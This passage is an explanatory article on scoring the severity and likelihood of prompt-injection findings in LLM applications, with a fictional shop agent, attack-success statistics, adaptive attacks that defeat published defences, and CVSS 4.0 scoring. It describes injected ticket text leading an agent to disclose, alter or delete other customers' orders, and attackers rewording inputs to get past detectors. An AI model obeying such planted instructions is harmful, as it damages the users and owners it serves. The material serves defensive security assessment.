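# Scoring the risk of AI security findings and keeping assessments of LLM applications current after release

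## Findings, severity, likelihood and risk

An LLM application is software built around a large language model, such as a chatbot, a program that sorts job applications, or an assistant that answers customers and looks up their orders. Companies test the security of these applications much as they test that of other software. Testers act as attackers, and when they get the application to do something its owner does not accept, and can repeat it, they record it as a finding. Someone then has to decide how serious the finding is, how likely a real attack is, and how soon to repair the flaw. These judgments can become outdated, since the owner may replace the model, the instructions or the connected systems the week after the test.

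### How an LLM application is put together

The model takes in text and generates text one token at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The rest of the application is ordinary software that prepares the model's input and acts on its output.

The developer writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions in plain language, which the application places before the user's input. Many applications also search a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and add them to the input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Tools are functions, such as searching the order database, sending an email or issuing a refund, that the model can invoke by writing a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software reads the request and runs the function. What the function can do depends on its permissions, the access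 rights of the account it runs under.

An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions through tools. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) describes agents as working in a loop, in which the model's output triggers a step of the task and the result goes back into the input for the model's next output. Each pass can bring in text that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

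The model receives all of this text in one stream. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the simplest form. The application joins a prompt *p* and outside data *d* end to end, and the model *F* computes *F*(*p* || *d*), where || means concatenation. In the paper's example, *p* tells the model to inspect a bug report and fix the problems, and *d* is the report. The person who files the report can put their own instructions into *d*.

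### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so the database engine never treats the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that security staff who think of the two attacks as alike will expect a fix that does not exist for language models. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far, and that text includes both instructions and data.

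Developers have still tried to separate instructions from outside text. The easiest way is to mark off the outside text, label it as untrusted and add a warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering habits that create no hard security boundary. A stronger method is to train the model to rank its sources. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes such "trust layers", with the developer's instructions at the top, the user's below them and text from tools at the bottom. However, the model follows a learned ranking only with some probability, and an attacker can run an optimiser until it finds an input that breaks the ranking. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of CV screening, also points out that a team that rents a hosted model cannot retrain it. Such a team might put a second model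 in front as a detector, but that model is open to the same manipulation.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (June 2026) proves that attacks through untrusted text cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The proof has three parts. First, the model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from using the shared representation. Second, the attention mechanism brings untrusted text into the same computation that determines what the model does next. Third, finite training cannot cover the endless ways of wording one instruction. The theorem rules out only perfect prevention, so a defence may still make an attack that usually works succeed only rarely.

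*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can do damage through the arguments of a tool call even when the agent obeys no foreign instruction, so cleanly separating instructions from data would not prevent every attack. For instance, a false order number in a customer's message may direct an agent to the wrong order. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, now advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

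### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is a user who types the text into the application, and indirect when the text arrives in data the application reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve them for interview. The difference matters for scoring because it changes who can attack and who is harmed. A direct injection requires access to the application, while an indirect one only requires a way to place text in data the application reads. NIST observes that the victim of an indirect injection is often the application's own user.

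A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to produce what its developers trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. An attack can be both a jailbreak and an injection, because the first term refers to the attacker's aim and the second to how the attack reaches the model. Some sources define these terms differently. For example, OWASP's current definition of prompt injection also includes a legitimate user's input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

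### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad the consequences would be if someone exploited the flaw. Likelihood is the probability that someone tries the attack and succeeds within a stated period, such as a year. Risk combines the two for a particular deployment. Most of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry *risk* likewise make risk a function of the harm an event would do and its likelihood.

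Suppose a museum and a public file-sharing site install the same document assistant, and a line of text in an uploaded file can make it delete the whole archive. If the two archives are equally valuable, the severity is the same. But an attack is more likely on the file-sharing site, where anyone can upload files, than at the museum, where only six staff archivists do. The file-sharing site therefore has an urgent problem, while the museum can probably wait for the next scheduled update.

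Both would get the same severity score. The best-known severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes such ratings, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NVD rates only a flaw's innate characteristics, leaving out attacker activity and the effect on any one organisation. When a vendor withholds details, NVD assumes the worst, so a flaw with no public details gets a 10.0. A team that prioritises repairs by these scores alone may spend a week on a flaw that no outsider can reach while a milder one, open to every customer, remains unfixed.

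Likelihood is harder to estimate than severity. OWASP put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks to LLM applications, but says that a ranking by recorded incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection and to few clean cases reaching a public database. That may well be right, but the count could also be low because attackers have so far taken little interest. *AI security testing*, a guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, and not to dismiss a very harmful outcome because it was rare in the tests.

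### What makes these findings hard to score

Ordinary software flaws also need judgement, but three features of LLM applications add to the difficulty.

The same message may hijack an LLM agent once and get a correct answer the next time, whereas a string that exploits a badly written database query will normally work again. The outcome varies because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the application usually draws from them at random. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence of safety. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to run each attack several times and report a rate instead of a pass or a fail.

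The harm from an injection depends on tools and permissions, which lie outside the model. An injection that produces a rude reply in one chatbot can empty a database in another whose model has a delete function. For applications that call tools, David C rates the impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Someone who scores a finding from the conversation transcript without checking what the agent's account can do is guessing. Practitioners seem to recognize this, since excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list.

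NIST cautions that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerability at one moment, and that the result may no longer hold once someone invents a new attack, adds data or improves the model. One company often trains the model, another hosts it and a third builds the application, so a provider's update can change how an application behaves even if its owner has changed nothing. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system. A later change to any of these is a reason to doubt the old result.

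### A support agent with two findings

The example used here to compare scoring methods is a fictional online shop that runs a support agent. Customers sign in and file tickets. The agent reads each ticket, uses tools that can read, change and delete orders, and replies to the customer. The tools run under a single account with rights over every customer's orders. The system prompt instructs the agent to touch only the orders of the customer who filed the ticket and not to reveal its instructions. Nothing outside the model enforces either rule, and no employee approves the agent's actions. The prompt contains working rules and descriptions of the tools, but no passwords or keys.

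**Finding A.** A signed-in customer hides instructions in a ticket, and the agent discloses, alters or deletes other customers' orders with no staff action.

**Finding B.** A signed-in customer gets the agent to reveal its system prompt.

Finding A is an indirect injection because the instructions arrive in a document that the agent reads as part of its work, even though the attacker has an account. It is also a confused deputy problem, in which a component with high privileges uses them on behalf of someone with few. Here the agent is allowed to see a stranger's order and the customer is not. The shop's mistake was to rely on the model to check who owns an order. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises enforcing authorisation outside the model, in deterministic code that can be audited. If the order tools made this check, the hidden instructions might still influence the agent,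 but the tools would not open the stranger's order.

People disagree more about Finding B. OWASP holds that a system prompt is not a secret, and that the danger comes from what developers put in it or make depend on it. On that view, the shop has lost little. The 2026 list widens the category to all hidden context, including retrieved documents and tool descriptions. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide to the category from the training company SecureFlag, rates the possible impact from informational to critical, depending on the contents. It also describes a case similar to the shop's, in which the attacker gets no credentials but learns the tools' names and parameters, and can target those tools in the next injection. Finding B could therefore make Finding A easier to carry out.

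Security researchers do report such leaks as vulnerabilities. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry called *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It covers prompts that leave a model unable to tell user input from the developer's directives, and a listing of the entry links it to 29 published vulnerabilities. In one from November 2026, signed-in users could make the chat assistant in OpsTree's REMS product disclose its hidden system prompt. According to the record, this disclosure makes further injections easier.

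For both findings, the shop's security team first records the attack in enough detail for another tester to follow and counts how often it works. The team then scores the severity, taking account of what the agent can do, judges how likely a real attack is, and sets a repair deadline. A second person checks the score. The team reruns its tests after the repair and after every later change to the system. It also checks on fixed dates that its attacks and scoring material are still current, and monitors the live agent in between.

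## Recording a finding and measuring how often the attack works

Before anyone can score a finding, its record has to show where the attacker started, where the attack text went in, what path it took and what it achieved. It should also describe the system the testers used and state how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and how they recognised a success. The shop's two records, with invented figures, look like this.

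| | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | An ordinary customer account | An ordinary customer account |
| Entry point | Hidden text in a ticket | Visible text in a ticket |
| Path | The agent reads the ticket and calls an order tool, which opens another customer's order | The agent reads the ticket and copies its system prompt into the reply |
| Goal reached | Disclosure, alteration or deletion of a test order belonging to someone else | Disclosure of the system prompt |
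| Baseline | Model version, prompt, tools, permissions, data and settings on the test date | The same |
| Attempts | 200 (20 tickets, 10 runs each) | 50 (5 tickets, 10 runs each) |
| Successes | 12 (8 disclosures, 3 alterations, 1 deletion) | 30 |
| Detection | A script checks the tool log, the order database and the reply | A script searches the reply for sentences from the prompt, and a tester reads the rest |

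The team should set the goal before the test starts, or testers will be tempted to count near misses. A run in which the agent repeats the hidden instructions but never accesses a stranger's order does not count towards Finding A. The path shows developers where they could add a fix.

The baseline has to describe the system that actually ran, and testers can be wrong about that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes two complications. In earlier tests, runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact used extended reasoning, because the default had changed and nobody had set the option explicitly. A safety filter also sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of coding agents, about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 went to the older model, and every successful attack was against that older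 model. A record that listed only "Fable 5.1" would have attributed the weakness to the wrong model.

### A test procedure for prompt injection

The OWASP AI Exchange guide sets out nine steps. Testers begin by collecting known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool, and check that the set covers the main strategies, such as overriding instructions, posing as a trusted role and encoding the text. They set aside attacks whose success the owner would accept, but keep them on file in case the owner becomes less tolerant.

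Next, the testers tailor the set of attacks to the application. A generic attack that makes the shop's agent swear reveals little about Finding A, so they write tickets aimed at the order tools. They then pair each attack with a detector, which lets them automate most of the test. In a similar example from the guide, a support ticket contains a request for a database password in white text on a white background. The detector checks whether the agent called the tool that retrieves passwords, and whether any tool then sent data outside. According to the guide, when an attack triggers actions, checking for these downstream effects is usually more effective than scanning the model's output.

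Testers should send attacks through the interface that the live system uses, so that its filters apply. If they send text straight to the model, they may find attacks that a filter would stop, or miss a fault in the software around the model. For indirect injection, the text must take the same route as other untrusted data. The shop's testers therefore file tickets through the customer form instead of pasting them into a prompt. They work on a copy of the shop's system with invented orders, because a successful attack may delete orders.

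The guide also recommends calling the tools directly, without the model, to see whether access control works by itself. Testers should first check that each control works in normal use, since otherwise they cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

After the basic attacks, testers vary the wording, encoding and formatting to try to evade detection. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the result little weight in the risk estimate because tools for rewording attacks are easy to get, so resistance to rewording mainly rules out casual attackers. Testers also run long conversations separately from single messages, because an agent that resists one message may fail after ten.

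The testers then run the whole set several times and examine the harm each successful attack caused. The application fails the test if the owner cannot accept that harm given how likely the attack text is to reach the system. If an attack sets off an alert and staff can respond in time, the owner may still accept the risk. Testers repeat the procedure regularly, and at least before deployment.

The test should also include ordinary requests, because a defence can block attacks in ways that also prevent legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a filter that blocked slightly more attacks than another defence but discarded every document it flagged. Under attack, the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

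### What a count of successes can show

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. For Finding A it is 12/200, or 6%. Another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different figure, so the team should report a range as well. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Wilson's formula is a good choice when rates may be close to zero:

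(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. Finding A's interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. Finding B's rate is 60%, with an interval from 46% to 72%. This interval is wide because the team made only 50 attempts.

An attack that fails in every test may still work some of the time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 100 attempts, solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives a bound of 2.95%. The bound is approximately 3/n, so the team would need about 300 failures in a row to lower it to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

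An attacker who makes k independent attempts, each with probability p of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, that is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. Even if the shop sees no successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could be 2.95%, the upper bound. An attacker with 100 attempts would then have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but it falls short of showing that the problem is solved. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is still 2.3%, and that bound applies only to attacks and scenarios like those in the test.

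### When attempts are not independent

Tests of prompt injection often break the assumptions behind these formulas. Suppose that 9 of Finding A's 12 successes came from one ticket and 3 from another, while the other 18 tickets never worked. The 6% rate would then describe none of the tickets, and an attacker who found the best one would keep using it and succeed nearly every time. The interval of 3.5% to 10.2% is also too narrow, because the 200 runs used only 20 tickets. If the team counts tickets instead, 2 out of 20 worked, and the interval is 3% to 30%. The team should report both counts and then run the best ticket again, since the highest of 20 results is likely to be partly luck.

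Repeated attempts also gain an attacker less when success rates vary between scenarios. If half of all scenarios have a 2% success rate and the other half have 0%, the average is 1%, but 100 tries at each would break only about 43% of them, compared with the 63% that the formula gives for a uniform 1% rate.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred, probably because attacks almost never worked in some scenarios.

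Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who studies each failure may have a better chance on the fiftieth try than on the first. A team that wants to know what an attacker can achieve in a hundred attempts should therefore make a hundred attempts instead of extrapolating from one.

Another problem is that attack tools find the same trick again and again. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which researchers ran two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model on 560 tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods neither had been trained on. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. The same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups.

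The researchers attribute this partly to repetition. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but these measured differences in wording, and an attack could pass RL-Hammer's with changed capital letters or irrelevant text. The test was small, with only forty tasks, and the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded. Still, a report of "thousands of successful attacks" is of little use unless it also says how many different techniques they used.

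### Mistakes in recognising success

A script can check reliably whether the agent deleted an order. Checking whether a reply gives harmful advice is harder to automate, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes. If the attack's true success rate is 1%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes are false. If the true rate is 60%, the measured rate with the same judge is about 55%, an underestimate.

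If an attack's true success rate is p, a judge that recognises a share a of successes and raises false alarms on a share b of failures will report a rate of ap + b(1 − p). A team can solve for p once it has measured a and b, which requires people to read a sample of the results. For the master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), two security professionals checked 91 of an automated judge's decisions. They agreed with 94.5% of them, and none of the disagreements was between a success and a failure. That is encouraging, but finding no such errors in 91 cases is still consistent with an error rate of about 3%, at which errors could outnumber real successes if the attack works only 1% of the time.

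The shop's testers can easily read all 12 recorded successes of Finding A. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among the 188 recorded failures, so the testers should also read a random sample of those failures.

The agent's reply may also hide what happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final reply, so that someone who read only the replies would miss it. In most scenarios the organisers used a program to check the agent's tool calls and a separate judge to score the reply from 0 to 10. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion for the reply. The organisers based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, so a different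 threshold would have given somewhat different success rates.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the defence responds and changes the attack to get around it. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed this for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Against most of them, attacks had succeeded almost none of the time in the original evaluations.

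Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Some attacks used mathematical optimisation or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the score of each attempt to write better attacks. Others used a search in which a language model suggested changes to existing attacks. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants, and checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded only by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

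Two of the defences change the prompt. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. A standard set of static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of four detectors let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth 71%.

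Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

On a selected subset of cases, the human participants together broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%. This comparison somewhat favours the humans because it pools many people's efforts. The researchers also gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and did not try to measure the resources needed to break each defence, so a rate of 95% does not mean that a casual attacker would succeed. They still see some value in detectors, which can stop unsophisticated attacks. But the experiment undermines the use of a low static rate as evidence of safety against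 a determined attacker.

Jannawar found the same pattern on a smaller scale. A hardened application resisted all 279 fixed prompts, but an algorithm that repeatedly altered and selected prompts bypassed its defenses within three to five rounds.

A better attack tool can even change which model looks more secure. Anthropic tested coding agents on 40 scenarios with two versions of Shade, an external attack tool, allowing 200 attempts per scenario. Its developers had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The rates below are the share of all attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on. Probes are an extra safeguard that inspects tool outputs before the model acts on them.

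| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much weaker against the newer one. Anthropic treats the newer test as a stress test because the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, which real attackers can rarely do. Its absolute rates are therefore a poor forecast for any live product. But the results of the older test gave no reason to expect that Opus 5's attack success rate could rise from under 3% to over 90%.

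### What competitions and system cards report

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe drew 464 participants and offered $40,000 in prizes. It ran on a platform owned by Gray Swan, a security company with more than 23,000 volunteer testers (Gray Swan, 2026). Participants attacked agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer screen. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

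Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 67,634 submissions, and 12.8% of those succeeded. A success rate can be calculated over all attempts or only over submissions. Either is valid, but a reader has to know which one a report uses. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so reworded copies of the same attack still count separately.

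Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. That is fair for what attackers know, but not for how skilled they are. The 3.2% success rate is an average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled people probably had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert attacker could do considerably better.

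Anthropic reports results on a benchmark built from attacks in such competitions. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the chance of at least one success was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, the best had a rate of 9.2% with fifteen attempts, and most had between 24% and 53%. These tests stop at fifteen attempts, so they don't directly measure how often an attacker would succeed with a hundred.

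Attack success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which an overall rate doesn't show. With fifteen attempts, attackers broke Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. The contrast was sharper for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, while in a test on a graphical interface the chance of a breach was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, attacks also succeed more often when they arrive through tools and outside content than when a user types them into the chat. The shop should therefore look for results on agents that read outside text and call tools,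 and be wary of rates for plain chat.

A model's measured attack success rate can change even when the named benchmark stays the same. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. By September, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results and started including answers from the older models that take over when a filter intervenes. A rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model, attack set and test set-up, which also complicates comparisons between releases.

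Comparisons between companies are harder still. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they differ in what they test and publish. Independent tests under common conditions would help, and the public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026 includes a benchmark for indirect injection. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, instead estimates what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differ more than a hundredfold. A cost is easier than a percentage to compare with what an attacker could gain. None of these figures covers the shop's prompt, tools and permissions, so they can help the shop choose a model but cannot replace its own test.

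### From a success rate to a likelihood

A measured rate estimates how often an attack works when someone tries it under conditions like those of the test. Likelihood also depends on how many people try and how often. If each hostile ticket has a 6% chance of working, the shop's yearly likelihood that at least one works is 6% with one ticket and 95% with 50 independent tickets. The shop's test helps estimate the success rate but not the number of attempts, for which the team needs evidence of real attacks.

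Test conditions can also be easier or harder for an attacker than real ones. Anthropic notes that attackers usually do not know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But a patient attacker may have months, while testers may have only an afternoon. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to judge the likelihood of an indirect injection by whether an attacker can get text into the data unnoticed. That is easy in the shop's case because the agent reads every ticket a customer files.

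A low success rate gives less protection when the attacker can reach many targets at once and success against any one of them is enough. Anthropic gives the example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the mail. If the attack has a 0.1% chance of working on each agent, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agent obeys is 63%.

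The same reasoning applies to the single deletion in Finding A, where one case in 200 is a rate of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 2.8%. At that rate, a customer who files 100 such tickets has a 39% chance of deleting someone else's order, if the attempts are independent. Because the tools have broad permissions, one successful ticket might delete far more than the single order deleted in the test. The team therefore records the deletion separately, so that it isn't obscured by the 6% average, and considers it when scoring severity.

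## Scoring severity with CVSS

CVSS turns a record like the shop's into a severity score. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the system and released version 4.0 in November 2023. An assessor chooses a value for each of eleven Base metrics, and a calculator converts the choices into a score. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. The assessor publishes the score with a vector, a string of abbreviations that records the choices. For example, AV:N means that the attack vector is the network. The shop's team scores its findings as follows, with each vector split into three parts.

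| | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:N | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:N |
| Harm to the vulnerable system | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H | VC:L/VI:N/VA:N |
| Harm to other systems | SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | SC:N/SI:N/SA:N |
| Score | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Severity band | High | Medium |

The first five metrics describe how hard the attack is, and the other six describe the damage. FIRST wrote them for ordinary software flaws, so several can be read in more than one way when the flaw is a prompt injection.

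### How hard the attack is

Attack vector (AV) records how close the attacker must be: Network, Adjacent, Local or Physical. The shop's customers file tickets over the internet, so both findings are Network. The choice is harder when the hostile text arrives in a file. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) rates a flaw as Local if one program downloads a malicious document and a separate, vulnerable program opens it. If the vulnerable program receives the data itself, the flaw is Network. By that rule, an injection is Local for a desktop assistant that opens a saved report and Network for an agent that fetches web pages.

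FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) defines attack complexity (AC) as High when the attacker has to evade a security technique or obtain a secret specific to the target. Some assessors would rate most injections High because developers train models to resist them, and the attacker has to find wording that gets past that training. Others would rate them Low because typing ordinary sentences into a form is about as simple as an attack can be. A low success rate does not by itself justify High, since FIRST states that the metric "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs. The shop chose Low because its only defence is the instructions in its system prompt.

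Attack requirements (AT) are conditions, other than deliberate defences, that an attack depends on. In version 3.1, attack complexity covered both deliberate defences and these other conditions, so the score fell by the same amount whether the attacker had to defeat memory protection or only had to keep trying until the timing was right. FIRST separated the two in version 4.0. Its main example of the value Present is a race condition, in which the attack works only if events happen in a certain order, and the attacker may have to launch it many times.

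The shop chose None for Attack Requirements because a customer needs no preparation and can file another ticket if the attack fails. Every copy of the agent also draws tokens at random, and FIRST reserves None for attacks that an attacker can carry out against all or most instances. This is the most debatable choice in Finding A's vector. The attack works in only 6% of runs and the attacker cannot control which tokens the application draws, so an assessor who chose Present would have good support in FIRST's wording. The team keeps the success rate in the record and can use it to estimate likelihood.

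Privileges required (PR) is Low when the attacker needs an ordinary user's rights. FIRST says this metric does not consider how the attacker obtains an account, such as through a free trial. It also says that self-created accounts generally do not count as a privilege requirement if attackers can grant themselves privileges as part of the attack. An assessor could therefore argue for None if anyone can open an account at the shop in a minute. The shop chose Low because the attacker must already be signed in as a customer to file the ticket.

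User interaction (UI) records whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part. Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox, and one message contains hidden instructions. Passive fits better than None here, even though the employee has done nothing unusual, because FIRST uses Passive for limited and involuntary participation, such as viewing a web page that someone has tampered with, and counts processes that a user starts. In the shop's case, the agent reads every ticket automatically and the only person involved is the attacker, so the value is None. If an employee had to approve each action, the value would be Active.

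### How much damage it does

FIRST separates harm to the vulnerable system (VC, VI and VA, for confidentiality, integrity and availability) from harm to subsequent systems (SC, SI and SA). The assessor must therefore decide where the vulnerable system ends, which is difficult for an agent that works through other services.

FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and set of security policies. For example, a database that serves only one smart speaker is part of the speaker's system. In the User Guide, FIRST also treats a web application and its database as one security scope when they share credentials. The shop's tools use a single account with full rights over the orders, so the team counts the agent, the tools and the order database as one system and sets all three subsequent-system impact metrics to None. Another assessor might place the flaw in the agent alone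 and treat the order database as a separate system that the agent damages. If the agent could also request refunds from an outside payment company, harm to that company's system would count as subsequent-system impact under either reading.

Finding A's confidentiality and integrity impacts are High. The agent disclosed only eight orders in the test, but the account can open and change every order, and FIRST asks assessors to score a reasonable final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve.

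A High rating for availability impact is harder to defend. In the User Guide, FIRST counts an attacker deleting all the files in a web directory as harm to integrity alone, because the web service still runs. The shop argues that an order service is useless to customers once their orders are gone. Under a strict reading of FIRST's advice, the value would be None.

For Finding B, the team rated confidentiality impact Low because the prompt is internal but contains no passwords or keys. FIRST advises assessors to score only the damage they know an attacker can do. For instance, a flaw that leaks an administrator's password counts only as a loss of confidentiality unless assessors know the attacker has somewhere to use it. Finding B's score therefore does not include the help a leaked prompt gives an attacker in preparing the next injection.

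### How much each choice matters

The table shows how the scores change if an assessor disagrees with one of the shop's choices.

| Alternative reading | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own choices | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Unreliable success is an attack requirement (AT:P) | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| A self-service account is not a privilege (PR:N) | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Another person's ordinary request triggers the attack (UI:P) | 8.6 | 5.1 |
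| Deleting orders harms integrity only (VA:N) | 8.6 | n/a |
| The order database is a separate system (all harm moves to SC, SI and SA) | 6.5 | n/a |
| The prompt contains a working key (VC:H) | n/a | 7.1 |
| The prompt is not confidential at all (VC:N) | n/a | 0.0 |

Some of these changes lower the score by a tenth of a point and others by more than two points. The sizes differ because of how FIRST built the formula. The metrics allow about 15 million combinations, which FIRST grouped into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts compared the sets in pairs, and FIRST used their answers to rank the sets with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rank players. Five members of FIRST's CVSS committee then marked where the severity bands should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers.

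Each set has a top score M, which goes to its most severe combination. The calculator works out the others as

score = M − (1/n) Σ gᵢdᵢ/Dᵢ

The sum runs over the n groups of metrics that have a less severe set. For each group, g is the gap between M and the score of the next set down, d is the number of single steps between the combination and the top of its set, and D is the largest number of steps possible within the set. A change within a set lowers the score by only a fraction of the gap, while a change that moves the finding into another set can lower it by the whole gap. Finding A would stay in its set if it needed passive interaction, but would drop into a lower one if it had an attack requirement.

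The shop's reviewers should therefore spend their time on attack requirements, privileges and the system boundary. They can leave the argument about deletion and availability unresolved, because it changes the score by only 0.1.

### Adding threats and local conditions

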